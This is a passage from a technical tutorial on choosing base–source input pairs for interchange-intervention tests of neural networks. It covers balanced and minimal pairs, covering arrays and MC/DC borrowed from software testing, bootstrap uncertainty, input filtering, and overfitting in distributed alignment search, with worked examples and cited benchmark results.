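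In tasks with many possible outputs, random sampling instead produces too few should-stay pairs. Only 6.7% of random pairs in the adder are should-stay pairs for S, so an experimenter has to construct them. For example, the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (2, 2, 7) have the same S, so the hypothesis predicts that the output stays 9. The output becomes 10 if the site holds the first number, 8 if it holds the second number, and 11 if it holds the whole sum.

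### Balancing the two kinds in RAVEL

The RAVEL task in MIB has this balance built in. It tests whether a method can find separate sites for a city's country, continent and language. The base is a prompt for one of these attributes, such as "Paris is on the continent of". Half of the sources are prompts for a different attribute, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city.

The next table shows what the model should answer about Paris after a swap from a source that mentions Tokyo, if the swapped site holds the continent.

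| Base asks for | If the site holds the continent | If it holds the whole city | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Asia | Asia | Europe |
| Country | France | Japan | France |

Mueller and colleagues choose the base prompts so that half ask for the attribute under test. A swap that replaces the whole city gives the right answer only on that half, and a swap that does nothing gives the right answer only on the other half. Both should score about 50%, or somewhat more when the two cities share an attribute.

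The choice of sources can also rule out the rival explanation that the intervention copies the source's finished answer. If the source prompts for the language people speak in Tokyo, its answer is "Japanese", which no hypothesis about continents predicts. A Wikipedia sentence doesn't prompt for any of the three attributes, so it has no finished answer to copy.

In the experiments, swapping the whole activation vector averaged 45% to 53% across layers, depending on the model and the attribute, and reached 53% to 62% at the best layer. Distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace to behave as the hypothesis predicts, averaged 57% to 75% and reached 64% to 85% at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues attribute the whole-vector swap's failure to the balanced design, which requires a method to change one attribute without changing the others.

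In their multiple-choice task, by contrast, swapping the whole vector at the best layer scored 99% or 100% for the hypothesis that a site holds the answer letter. Every source in that task changes the correct letter, so carrying more than the letter does not lower a swap's score on any pair.

The gap in RAVEL remained wide in a later competition on the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that two new methods averaged 70% to 84% on a Llama model, against 47% to 53% for the whole vector. They also caution that a sufficiently flexible method can find variables that the model doesn't contain, a risk that balanced pairs don't remove.

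Testing every pair of inputs doesn't make a whole-state swap more informative. In the GPT-2 experiment, the hypothesis that a site holds the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer. The site could span all the prompt's tokens, and a 256-dimensional subspace was enough to carry the input's whole effect. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial because it makes no claim about intermediate steps.

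### What minimal pairs hold fixed

A minimal pair is a base and a source that differ in a single feature. Most information a site might carry besides the variable is the same in both inputs, so copying it changes little. This limits side effects but doesn't rule them out. For example, the two-neuron network for "p and q" failed on a pair in which only p differed.

The choice of feature also changes what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues give the example of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". If the source replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the correct name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the correct name.

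The drawback of minimal pairs is that a feature that never varies can't help distinguish hypotheses. For the eight ordered pairs in the running example that differ only in C, the Y hypothesis predicts the source's output. The network also produces that output, because the swap transfers the only difference between the inputs. This wrong hypothesis therefore scores 100% against a do-nothing baseline of 25%, so even a careful reader who checks the baseline would accept it.

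The eight pairs that differ only in A give a very different result because C is the same in both inputs, so the swap has no effect. The wrong hypothesis scores 75%, its baseline. A set of minimal pairs therefore has to vary each feature in turn, and the experimenter should score each group separately.

MIB's two-digit addition task is a real example of the trade-off. It tests the hypothesis that a site holds the carry bit, which is 1 when the units digits add up to ten or more. Half of the sources are random, and the other half are close to the base. In the close ones, Mueller and colleagues keep parts of the input and output fixed so that the swap is less likely to have unintended effects. The table uses one published example of each kind.

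| Base | Source | If the site holds the carry | If it holds the finished sum | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 75 | 11 + 71 | 82 | 82 | 92 |
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 32 | 77 | 42 |

(The paper describes the near-minimal sources as leaving the carry unchanged, but its example flips the carry, and the text goes on to say that these sources always require a change in the output.)

The near-minimal pair in the first row distinguishes the carry from no effect, but not from the finished sum. The tens digits are the same in base and source, and both sums end in 2, so the two answers differ only by the carry. The "isolate E" set had the same problem in the equality task. The random pair in the second row distinguishes all three. Changing one more digit in the first pair would fix it. With the source 11 + 51, the carry hypothesis still predicts 82, but the finished sum is 62.

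The mix of sources also affects how to interpret the scores. According to Mueller and colleagues, swapping the carry changes the output for half of the random sources. A site with no effect on the output should therefore score about 50% on the random half and zero on the near-minimal half, or 25% overall. If all the near-minimal pairs resemble the published example, a site that holds the finished sum should score about 50% overall, almost all of it from those pairs. The best carry score was 65%, for a Llama model. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in the Llama results, and these reference scores support that interpretation.

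### Changing some positions in the base and the rest in the source

If the output has several parts, a single base-source pair can test whether an intervention changes the parts it should and leaves the others unchanged. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* to study networks that read a sequence of up to nine tokens and then repeat it. They first hypothesized that the network's state stores the token at each position in a separate subspace.

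They began with a random target sequence and selected each position with a 50% chance. To make the base, they replaced the tokens at the selected positions with random ones. To make the source, they replaced the tokens at all the other positions. Here is their example, with positions 1 and 3 selected:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | b | d | a | c |
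| Base | X | d | Y | c |
| Source | b | 4 | a | 1 |

Copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source into the base should make the network output the target, which has the source's first and third tokens and the base's second and fourth. A swap that does nothing leaves the base's first and third tokens in place, and a swap that copies the entire state also brings in the source's second and fourth. For a nine-token sequence with 30 possible symbols, either swap would produce the target by luck about 0.3% of the time.

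The baseline is so low that the scores are easy to interpret. The swaps succeeded in 100% of cases for networks with a 1,024-dimensional state, 91% at 512 dimensions, 18% at 256, and at most 1% below that. But the scheme requires the whole output to match, so a failed pair doesn't by itself show which position went wrong.

Csordás and colleagues had to change the scheme for their second hypothesis, that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. Each token away from the ends then belongs to two variables, so selecting half of the tokens would replace about three quarters of the variables. The test would have been too easy because most of the state would come from the source. Instead, they swapped one token at a time and kept its neighbours the same in base and source, so that the swap wouldn't bring in a wrong neighbour. On these pairs, the 256-dimensional networks scored 97%. The two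 smallest sizes still scored only 1%, so the researchers looked for a different kind of representation in them.

### Drawing the variable's value first

The rules so far do not control the variable's value. If one value is much more common than the others, most pairs will be uninformative, because base and source will have the same value and the hypothesis will predict no change. For example, if the variable is true on 95% of inputs, base and source have the same value in 90.5% of random pairs. Making the variable true in half of the bases and, independently, in half of the sources lowers that share to 50%.

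For a variable with more values, the experimenter can draw a value uniformly from its range and then choose a source that produces it. In the adder, S ranges from 0 to 18. Random digits produce a sum of 0 in only 1% of sources and a sum of 9 in 10%, while uniform drawing produces each of the 19 values in 5.3% of sources, so it tests the extremes of the range more often. But it doesn't make rivals vary independently of S. For example, a source with S equal to 18 always has 9 as its first number.

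Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, extend this idea to several variables. They compare more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten simulated systems, ranging from logic circuits to a gas, for which they know a correct high-level description. Their own score is an error measure, the causal abstraction error. It compares the detailed system with the high-level description under many interventions, which they draw in three stages:

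1. Draw the number of high-level variables to change, with every number equally likely up to a set maximum.
2. Draw which variables to change, with every group of that size equally likely.
3. Draw a value for each of these variables, uniformly from its range.

Drawing the number of variables first keeps small and large groups from becoming rare. If an experimenter instead selects each of nine variables with a 50% chance, as Csordás and colleagues did with positions, only 1.8% of draws select exactly one variable. The hierarchical sampler does so in 11% of draws if the maximum is left at nine. Changing one variable at a time makes a failure easy to locate, while changing several can reveal interactions that single changes miss.

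The drawn values belong to the high-level description, so the experimenter still has to represent them in the low-level system. In the top-down version, Méloux and colleagues sample a low-level state that corresponds to each value. In the bottom-up version, they draw the low-level states directly, then work out which high-level values they represent. An explanation with zero error under one version also has zero error under the other. For a wrong explanation, the two versions can give different error estimates and need different numbers of draws to show that it is wrong.

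One of their systems is a gene network in which each gene has several levels of activity, while the high-level description has only on and off. They added noise to make the explanation invalid, then measured how many interventions top-down and bottom-up sampling each needed to distinguish it reliably from the valid one. Top-down sampling needed 25 to 30, and bottom-up sampling needed more. The threshold between on and off may explain the difference. Suppose each gene had four levels and only the highest counted as on. Drawing each gene's level uniformly would turn two given genes on together in 1 of 16 cases, whereas drawing on or off uniformly would do so in 1 of 4. An error that appears only when both genes are on would therefore show up four times as often when drawing on or off.

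For most of the plotted systems, both bottom-up and top-down sampling were almost certain to detect an error within 30 interventions, although errors confined to rare cases take more. Drawing random inputs to a neural network resembles bottom-up sampling, because each value of the variable appears as often as the inputs produce it. Top-down sampling is easy to imitate by grouping the inputs by the variable's value, drawing a group, and then drawing an input from it. Sampling activations directly is riskier, because it can put the network in states it would never otherwise reach.

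Méloux and colleagues also include should-stay tests for the parts an explanation leaves out. They add noise to those parts or resample them, then check that the high-level result doesn't change. In one of their controlled cases, a variable outside the explanation influenced the result, and only the versions of their measure that included this check detected it. The full measure detected all six controlled failures, compared with two for IIA. In a neural network, the equivalent test would replace activations outside the claimed sites and check that the output stays the same.

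### The rules compared on one example

The next table applies the different rules to the running example, in which the site holds C and the hypothesis says Y.

| Rule for drawing pairs | Do-nothing baseline | Score of the wrong hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Every ordered pair | 53% | 81% |
| Exactly one feature differs | 58% | 83% |
| Only C differs | 25% | 100% |
| Y true in half of the bases and half of the sources | 50% | 82% |
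| Half should-change pairs, half should-stay pairs | 50% | 81% |
| Value of Y drawn first for the source, base random | 50% | 80% |
| Should-change pairs only | 0% | 70% |
| Separating pairs only | 25% | 0% |

Balancing brings the baseline to 50% but barely affects the wrong hypothesis's score, because the balancing rules use only the hypothesis under test and don't make Y and C disagree more often. Lowering that score substantially requires taking the rival hypothesis into account when choosing pairs.

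If every pair is a separating pair, the set tests only the rivals on the list. Mixing in random pairs is a reasonable compromise. With half of each, the wrong hypothesis scores 41% against a baseline of 39%, and the random pairs can still expose a rival that the experimenter didn't foresee.

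## Covering combinations of values

Random pairs can expose a rival hypothesis that nobody listed, but only if the right combination of feature values happens to occur. An experimenter can instead choose the pairs so that every combination up to a given size occurs at least once. Software testers developed methods for doing this with program inputs. The case for applying those methods to base–source pairs is based on arithmetic, not on results from interpretability.

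The weakest kind of coverage only requires every feature to take each of its values. In the running example, where the network computes Y = (A and B) or C, two pairs are enough. In one, A, B and C are all false in both base and source, and in the other they are all true in both. No hypothesis can fail on these pairs, because base and source are identical. The same is true of pairing each of the eight inputs with itself, even though those pairs contain every combination of A, B and C in the base and every combination in the source.

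The combinations that matter include values from both the base and the source. Testers use the term "factor" for each quantity that a test sets. If each input has k true-or-false features, a pair has 2k factors, k from each input. There are then 4^k possible ordered pairs, which is 64 for three features, 1,024 for five and more than a million for ten.

### Covering arrays

A set of tests has t-way coverage if, for any t factors, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. A table of such tests, with one row per test and one column per factor, is a covering array. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a two-way array for four true-or-false factors that needs only 5 of the 16 possible rows. Here are its rows as base–source pairs for a task with two features, with T for true and F for false:

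| Base | Source |
|---|---|
| FF | FF |
| FT | TT |
| TF | TT |
| TT | FT |
| TT | TF |

For any two of the four factors, each of the four combinations of values appears in at least one of the five pairs. For example, the first feature is false in the base and true in the source in the second row, and true in the base and false in the source in the fourth.

The savings grow quickly with the number of features. The next table gives the smallest possible sizes, as listed in both *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) and *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010).

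| Features | Factors in a pair | All ordered pairs | Two-way | Three-way | Four-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 64 | 6 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 | 12 | 4,096 | 7 | 15 | 24 |

With five features, 6 pairs are enough for two-way coverage, compared with 1,024 for an exhaustive test, because each pair contains 45 two-way combinations. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST tutorial (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), states that the number of tests needed for t-way coverage of n factors with v values each grows roughly as v^t log n. Adding features therefore adds few tests, but raising t adds many. The tutorial gives the example of a panel of 34 on–off switches, which has 17 billion settings but needs only 33 tests for three-way coverage and 85 for four-way coverage. A pair of inputs with 17 true-or-false features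 also has 34 factors.

Random pairs also reach full coverage eventually. For m true-or-false factors that are independent and true half the time, Lawrence and colleagues show that the chance of missing some t-way combination in n random tests is at most

2^t · C(m, t) · (1 − 2^−t)^n,

where C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from m. With five features and t = 4, this falls below 5% at 173 pairs, compared with 24 in the smallest array. Many interchange experiments use thousands of pairs, so if the features vary freely, a random set will usually have four-way coverage anyway.

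For a large experiment, covering combinations is most useful as a check on an existing set of inputs. A missing combination shows that the procedure for generating inputs makes some features depend on each other. For example, if all multiple-choice questions label their options A to D in order, the letter B never occurs with position 3. A two-way check on letter and position finds this before anyone has thought of the two as rival variables. The earlier set of six inputs, on which "A and B" was always false, also fails a two-way check, because A and B are never true together.

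### Full three-way coverage with a score of 100%

Two-way and even three-way coverage can still fail to expose a wrong hypothesis. Suppose again that the site holds C and the experimenter believes it holds Y. Twelve of the 64 ordered pairs distinguish C from Y. If the experimenter tests only the other 52, the wrong hypothesis scores 100%, even though those pairs include all eight combinations of values for any three of the six factors.

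This is possible because three values can't guarantee both conditions that a pair must meet to separate Y from C. C must be false in the source, and "A and B" must differ between base and source. Suppose A and B are true and C is false in the source. If A and B are also true in the base, "A and B" doesn't change, and the pair is one of the 52. Any other choice of three values also allows a pair that doesn't separate the variables.

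Fixing a fourth value can remove that possibility. If A is also false in the base, "A and B" is false whatever B is. The Y hypothesis predicts true and the network outputs false. B and C can still be true or false in the base, so four pairs have these values, and all four are among the twelve missing pairs. A set with four-way coverage must include at least one of them.

This gap is easy to miss if coverage is reported only as a percentage. The 52 pairs contain 98% of the four-way combinations (236 of 240), but the four missing ones are the only combinations that force Y and C to disagree.

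A three-way set of the smallest possible size can fail in the same way. For example, the 12 pairs in which exactly one or exactly five of the six factors are true give three-way coverage, but none of them separates Y from C. If only one factor is true, "A and B" is false in both inputs. If five are true, either C is true in the source or "A and B" is true in both inputs. The wrong hypothesis scores 100% on these pairs, compared with 83% for a do-nothing baseline.

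The smallest set that gives four-way coverage has 21 pairs. Lawrence and colleagues describe a simple way to build it, which here is to take every pair in which exactly one or exactly four of the six factors are true. This works because, for any fixed values of four factors, the other two can add zero, one or two true values. The number of true factors can therefore be any of three consecutive numbers, which always include 1 or 4.

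Four of these 21 pairs separate Y from C, so the wrong hypothesis scores 17 out of 21, or 81%, about the same as on all 64 pairs. Both surveys report that any other such array can be obtained from this one by reordering the rows or columns or by swapping true and false in some columns. Across all these versions, between 2 and 6 pairs separate Y from C, so the wrong hypothesis scores between 71% and 90%.

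Four-way coverage thus guarantees that this wrong hypothesis fails somewhere, but not that its average score is low. It is therefore useful to check whether any pair fails reliably. In a noisy network, one failure among 21 swaps could be an accident, so the experimenter should run each row with many different concrete inputs. With 20 versions of each row and 5% noise, a row should fail about once under the right hypothesis. A row that fails all 20 times is strong evidence against the hypothesis, even if the average over all rows is fairly high.

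### Choosing t from the rivals

Software testers choose t partly from experience. In the systems that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, every failure could be triggered by a combination of at most four to six factors. In a NASA application, single values triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of at most two values triggered 93%, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%. Kuhn and colleagues suggest starting with t = 2, raising t until the tests find no errors, and then perhaps raising it once more.

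These figures don't apply to interchange interventions. Fixing a single value can't force two hypotheses to disagree, because base and source can still be identical. A combination that forces a disagreement must therefore give at least one feature different values in base and source, which takes at least two factors. The stopping rule can also fail. In the running example, an unlucky experimenter could find no failures in a two-way set or in the 12-pair three-way set that follows, and stop one level too early.

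A safer method is to derive t from the list of rivals. For every two hypotheses, the experimenter finds the smallest number of values that forces their predictions to differ. The largest of these numbers is the t that guarantees a separating pair for every comparison. For the six hypotheses in the running example, the numbers are:

| | Y | A | B | C | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
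| Y | | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A | | | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | | | | 3 | 4 |
| C | | | | | 3 |

Three-way coverage guarantees a separating pair for 8 of the 15 comparisons, and four-way coverage guarantees one for all 15.

Four hand-picked pairs already tell these six rivals apart, so a covering array would be wasteful if there were no others. The other 17 pairs protect against rivals that aren't on the list. If fixing some four values is enough to make a variable's prediction differ from the hypothesis's, the array contains a pair that separates the two, even if nobody thought of that variable. The array can still miss a difference that depends on more values than it was built to cover. The two-neuron network for "p and q" described earlier failed on exactly one of its 16 pairs, and only a test of all 16 is certain to include a particular pair. NIST's five-row array contains the failing pair, with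 base FT and source TT, but swapping true and false in every column gives an equally valid array that doesn't.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Some combinations of values are impossible. In two-digit addition, for example, the carry bit can't be 1 if one of the units digits is 0. The experimenter chooses the base and source separately, so such conflicts normally arise within one input, not between the two.

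If some rows of a finished array contain impossible combinations, deleting those rows is a mistake, because each one also covers other combinations. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has to run on different operating systems, browsers and network protocols. Ten tests give two-way coverage, but two of them combine Internet Explorer with a system on which it isn't available. Deleting both would also remove the only test of Linux with one of the protocols. Their software lets the user specify which combinations are impossible, then builds an array that covers all the others, which takes only nine tests in this case.

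The experimenter should rule out a combination of values as impossible only if the claim about the site also excludes inputs with that combination. Suppose a dataset for the running example never has A and B true together, and the experimenter enters a rule that this is impossible. The 36 pairs from the remaining six inputs then cover every combination the rule allows, but the wrong hypothesis still scores 100%. The experimenter must decide separately whether to construct inputs that are possible but never occur naturally.

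If every combination of values that would make two rival variables disagree is impossible, no admissible input can separate them, and the experiment can support only the claim that the site holds one or the other.

### Features with many values

A covering array also needs a short list of values for each factor. With v values per factor, four-way coverage takes at least v^4 tests, which is 81 for three values and 10,000 for ten. Kuhn and colleagues recommend keeping the number of values per factor below about 8 to 10 and dividing longer ranges into groups. Ideally, every value in a group affects the program in the same way. In their example, a program grants access between 9 am and 5 pm, so the sensible groups are the periods before, during and after those hours. Picking evenly spaced values without looking at the specification can miss important cases.

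The input groups for an interchange intervention should reflect rival hypotheses as well as the one being tested. The carry hypothesis gives two groups, inputs whose units digits add up to less than ten and inputs whose units digits add up to ten or more. If a rival hypothesis is that the site only records whether the first units digit is at least 5, each group needs to be split by that variable too. Otherwise the experimenter might use 8 + 7 for "carry" and 2 + 3 for "no carry", and the two variables would always agree. Splitting the groups adds cases where they differ, such as 4 + 8, which has a carry although its first digit is below 5, and 5 + 2, which has no carry although its first digit is 5. Drawing new digits from the group for each swap gives some protection against rivals that would require even smaller groups. Values next to a threshold need extra attention because errors are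 more common there.

Sometimes the right factor is a relation between values. In the hierarchical equality task, each of the four items might have hundreds of possible values, so covering combinations of them would take a huge array. The algorithm uses only the two equality relations, however. Treating these as the factors gives four, two from the base and two from the source, and only 16 kinds of pair, few enough to test them all. This grouping is too coarse to test the rival hypothesis that the site holds only the first item, so the items themselves should still vary at random within each kind.

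### Making each condition matter

Covering arrays don't take a program's logic into account, but another software testing standard, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), does. A condition is a true-or-false part of a decision, such as A in "(A and B) or C". MC/DC requires tests in which every condition takes both values and changes the outcome on its own. Kuhn and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires it for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

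Giving each condition both values is a weaker standard than MC/DC. For the decision "A or B", the tests FT and TF do this, but the outcome is true both times. MC/DC also requires FF, because comparing it with each of the other tests shows that changing either condition alone can change the outcome.

For an interchange intervention, the experimenter can apply MC/DC to the hypothesised algorithm and use the two tests for each condition as a base and a source. In the running example, A changes the outcome only if B is true and C is false. B likewise needs A true and C false, and C needs "A and B" false. One pair for each condition gives the following predictions, with inputs in the order A, B, C:

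| Base | Source | "A and B" | Y | A | B | C | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTF | TTF | T | T | T | F | F | F |
| TFF | TTF | T | T | F | T | F | F |
| FTF | FTT | F | T | F | F | T | F |

No two hypotheses make the same three predictions, so these pairs distinguish all six with one pair fewer than the earlier hand-built set. If the site holds C, the do-nothing baseline scores zero and the Y hypothesis scores 33%, compared with 83% on all pairs that differ in a single feature. Most of those single-feature pairs change a feature where it doesn't affect the outcome, and MC/DC leaves them out. For the two-neuron network, running the MC/DC pair for p in both directions also guarantees that the test includes the one failing pair.

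However, MC/DC only covers the logic that the experimenter has written down. Suppose the site holds Y, but the network also passes C to the output by a second route that the swap doesn't touch. The output after a swap is true whenever Y is true in the source or C is true in the base. C is false in all three bases above, so this network matches the Y hypothesis on every pair. A base of FFT with a source of FFF exposes the second route, because the hypothesis predicts false and the network outputs true. Any set with three-way coverage also exposes it, since it must contain a pair with C true in the base and both A and C false in the source. Running the third MC/DC pair in the opposite direction would expose it too. But MC/DC pairs chosen in this way change only one feature at a time, so in either direction they miss effects that appear only when two features change together. Three-way coverage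 can also miss these effects, because the set of all pairs that differ in at most one feature has three-way coverage. Guaranteeing that every two features change together in some pair requires four-way coverage.

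## How small and uniform sets inflate agreement

The number of pairs in an intervention set is a poor guide to how much the set tests. Thousands of pairs may come from a handful of inputs, or a filter may have removed the inputs on which the hypothesis would fail. If an optimiser chose the site, it may have fitted the site to those particular pairs. Each of these problems can give a wrong hypothesis a high score, but they have different signs and remedies.

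### Ninety pairs from ten inputs

Ten inputs give 90 ordered pairs of different inputs, but only ten distinct sources. Suppose a hypothesis about two-digit addition fails only when the source has a carry that runs through both columns, as in 47 + 58. The units digits must then add up to ten or more, and the tens digits to exactly nine. With random digits from 0 to 9, that happens in 4.5% of inputs. If a case has frequency p, the chance that none of n independent sources includes it is (1 − p)^n. For this carry, the chance is 63% with ten sources, and would be 1.6% if each of the 90 pairs had its own source.

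Reusing inputs also makes the score less reliable. In the running example, the network computes Y = (A and B) or C, the site holds C, and the experimenter believes the site holds Y. This wrong hypothesis scores 81.25% on average, but the score varies from set to set. The next table shows how much it varies for a noiseless network and randomly drawn inputs.

| Inputs | Ordered pairs | Standard deviation of the score | The same, if the pairs were independent | Independent pairs with equal precision |
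|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10.3 points | 4.1 points | 14 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 3.1 points | 0.4 points | 160 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 1.0 points | 0.04 points | 1,600 |

Ninety pairs from ten inputs are only about as informative as 14 independent pairs because each input appears in 18 of them, nine times as the source and nine times as the base. One unusual input can therefore shift the whole score. About 6% of the time, none of the 90 pairs separates Y from C, usually because "A and B" is false in all ten inputs, and the wrong hypothesis scores 100%. With 90 independent pairs, the chance of this is less than one in a hundred million.

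An experimenter can detect the problem by scoring each source and each base separately. If the failures are concentrated in one or two inputs, a new draw of inputs could give a very different result. Using fresh inputs for every pair takes less extra computation than one might expect. Ninety swaps need 90 runs with replaced activations either way, so using 90 sources instead of ten raises the total from 100 runs to 180.

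If the experimenter reuses inputs, the confidence interval has to account for it. According to the position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers typically report IIA as a single number, although it comes from a finite sample of pairs. The paper recommends methods such as the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recomputes the score each time.

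The bootstrap should resample inputs rather than pairs. Resampling pairs treats the 90 results as independent and gives an interval of roughly ±8 points in the example, when the true uncertainty is about ±20. The experimenter draws ten inputs with replacement, collects the recorded results for all pairs among them, and computes the score. Pairs that match an input with its own copy don't count, because that swap changes nothing. This requires no new runs of the network. The experimenter should resample both bases and sources if they come from separate pools, and should resample templates if the inputs come from a few sentence templates.

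Like any other interval, a correct bootstrap interval can't reveal a case that is missing from all ten inputs.

### Keeping only the inputs that the network gets right

Many studies, including the MIB benchmark, first discard every input that the network answers incorrectly, so that the network's failures at the task don't count against the hypothesis.

The filter can also remove the evidence that the network uses a different algorithm. Suppose the task is still (A and B) or C, but the network has learned a shortcut that ignores B and outputs "A or C". It answers seven of the eight inputs correctly and fails only on (true, false, false). The experimenter believes a site holds "A and B", but it holds A.

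On all 64 pairs, this hypothesis fails 8 times and scores 87.5%. The filter removes one input, which leaves 49 pairs with 3 failures and raises the score to 94%. All three remaining failures have (true, false, true) as the source. The network's output for that input is correct because C is true. But copying its A into a base where C is false makes the network output true, whatever the base's B is, when the hypothesis predicts false. If the dataset also lacks this input, A always has the same value as "A and B", and the wrong hypothesis scores 100%.

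*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that if some explanation fits every test exactly, removing tests can enlarge the set of explanations that fit but can't shrink it. Filtering out tests therefore can't make a comparison of rival hypotheses stricter, so its benefit has to come from removing noise.

Reporting only the overall share of discarded inputs would hide the problem. In the example, that share is 12.5%, which looks like ordinary error. But a breakdown by stratum (a group of inputs with a shared property) shows that the filter removes half of the inputs in which A is true and B is false, and none of the others. Errors concentrated in one stratum like this suggest that the network follows another rule there, whereas similar error rates across all strata would suggest noise.

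The experimenter should therefore report the number of inputs in each stratum before and after filtering, and the score with and without the filter. It also helps to state the suspected rule as a rival hypothesis. In the example, the hypothesis that the site holds A in the algorithm "A or C" predicts the network's output on all 64 pairs, including the wrong answers. The filter reduces the share of pairs on which this rival and the original hypothesis make different predictions from 12.5% to 6%.

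### Letting an optimiser choose the site

The examples so far assume that the experimenter has picked the site by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it instead. Geiger and colleagues introduced the method in their 2023 paper on finding alignments, because trying every group of neurons takes too long and because one neuron can help to represent several variables. The experimenter chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, k, and the search then repeats these steps:

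1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activation vector of each at the chosen layer.
2. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix R, which expresses them in new coordinates without losing information.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and convert the result back to the original coordinates.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the probability that the network gives to the output the hypothesis predicts.
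5. Adjust R by gradient descent to raise that probability, keeping the network's own weights fixed.

In symbols, the vector after the swap is

h_new = h_base + RᵀPR(h_source − h_base),

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The search minimises the sum of −log p(predicted output) over the training pairs, which in practice means finding the subspace with the highest IIA on them.

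In a noiseless network, a wrong hypothesis U tested at a fixed site that holds V scores exactly 1 − sep(U, V). A search can choose any subspace in the layer, so if it finds the one whose variable has the lowest separation rate from U, U can score at least 1 minus that rate.

With uniform pairs, that minimum can be 100%. On the six inputs where "A and B" is false, Y always equals C. If a search for Y finds the subspace holding C instead, it fits every training pair perfectly, so gradient descent can stop there. Testing on other pairs from the same six inputs also gives 100%.

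If there are few pairs, the search may fit them without finding a real variable. Choosing a 512-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional vector means setting about 262,000 independent numbers, and with enough freedom the search can exploit accidental features of individual pairs.

Even when the fit is genuine, a high score needs interpretation. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a subspace with 100% IIA for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. But they could split the subspace into two parts, one for the identity of each word. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the swaps alone could not distinguish a representation of the relation from representations of the two words. In the hierarchical equality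 task, by contrast, they found representations of equality that they could not split into representations of the separate items.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

DAS uses an orthogonal matrix, so it can only find variables that occupy linear subspaces. The theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible function can replace the matrix, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations at each layer, and that for each output, every layer has some activation vector that can produce it.

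Roughly, if every input has its own activation vector, a sufficiently flexible map can work like a look-up table with an entry for each input. The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that an optimiser could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare it to an extreme form of overfitting.

One of their experiments directly shows how the number of pairs affects IIA. They used a reversible neural network as a flexible map to test the hypothesis that a site in a small network for the equality task holds the first item itself. With 1,280,000 training pairs, IIA on those pairs never exceeded 0.55, which is close to chance for a true-or-false output. With 1,000 training pairs and the same network, hypothesis and type of map, it was above 0.99. An experimenter who looked only at the smaller training set would have concluded that the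 site holds the item.

Large training sets did not always prevent a spurious match. When Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the network computes the two equalities, their most flexible maps reached over 80% IIA in untrained networks with random weights, on pairs not used to train the maps.

They found the same in language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the proposed variable recorded which name is repeated. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and fitted each map with a million swaps. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA in untrained models of every size. The maps also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task, though less accurately. An IIA above the network's own accuracy is a warning sign, because the map may be supplying a computation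 that the network lacks.

These tests used new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear one did reasonably well. Although there had been a million swaps, they all drew on the same set of names, and changing the names separated the trained network from the untrained one.

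Restricting the search to linear maps reduces the problem but does not remove it. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA for linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's performance during training much more closely than IIA for non-linear maps did, but it still sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy. A linear map will also miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly.

### Three controls for fitted alignments

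The experiment with new names suggests the first control, which is to test on held-out values and combinations. Holding out whole names, letters or combinations of features tests whether the alignment depends on those particular values, whereas a random split only tests whether it works on more pairs of the same kind. In the running example, an experimenter could fit the alignment for Y on the 36 pairs from the six inputs and test it on the 28 pairs that contain at least one of the other two inputs. If the search has found C, the score falls from 100% to 57%, which is the do-nothing baseline for those 28 pairs.

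A failure on held-out values doesn't prove that the variable is absent from the layer. The search may have missed the right subspace because a wrong one fitted the training pairs equally well. The experimenter should refit the alignment on more varied pairs and hold out something else.

The second control is a set of networks with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" because they had not corrected for the number of places they looked. The test applies the complete method to B randomised networks and computes

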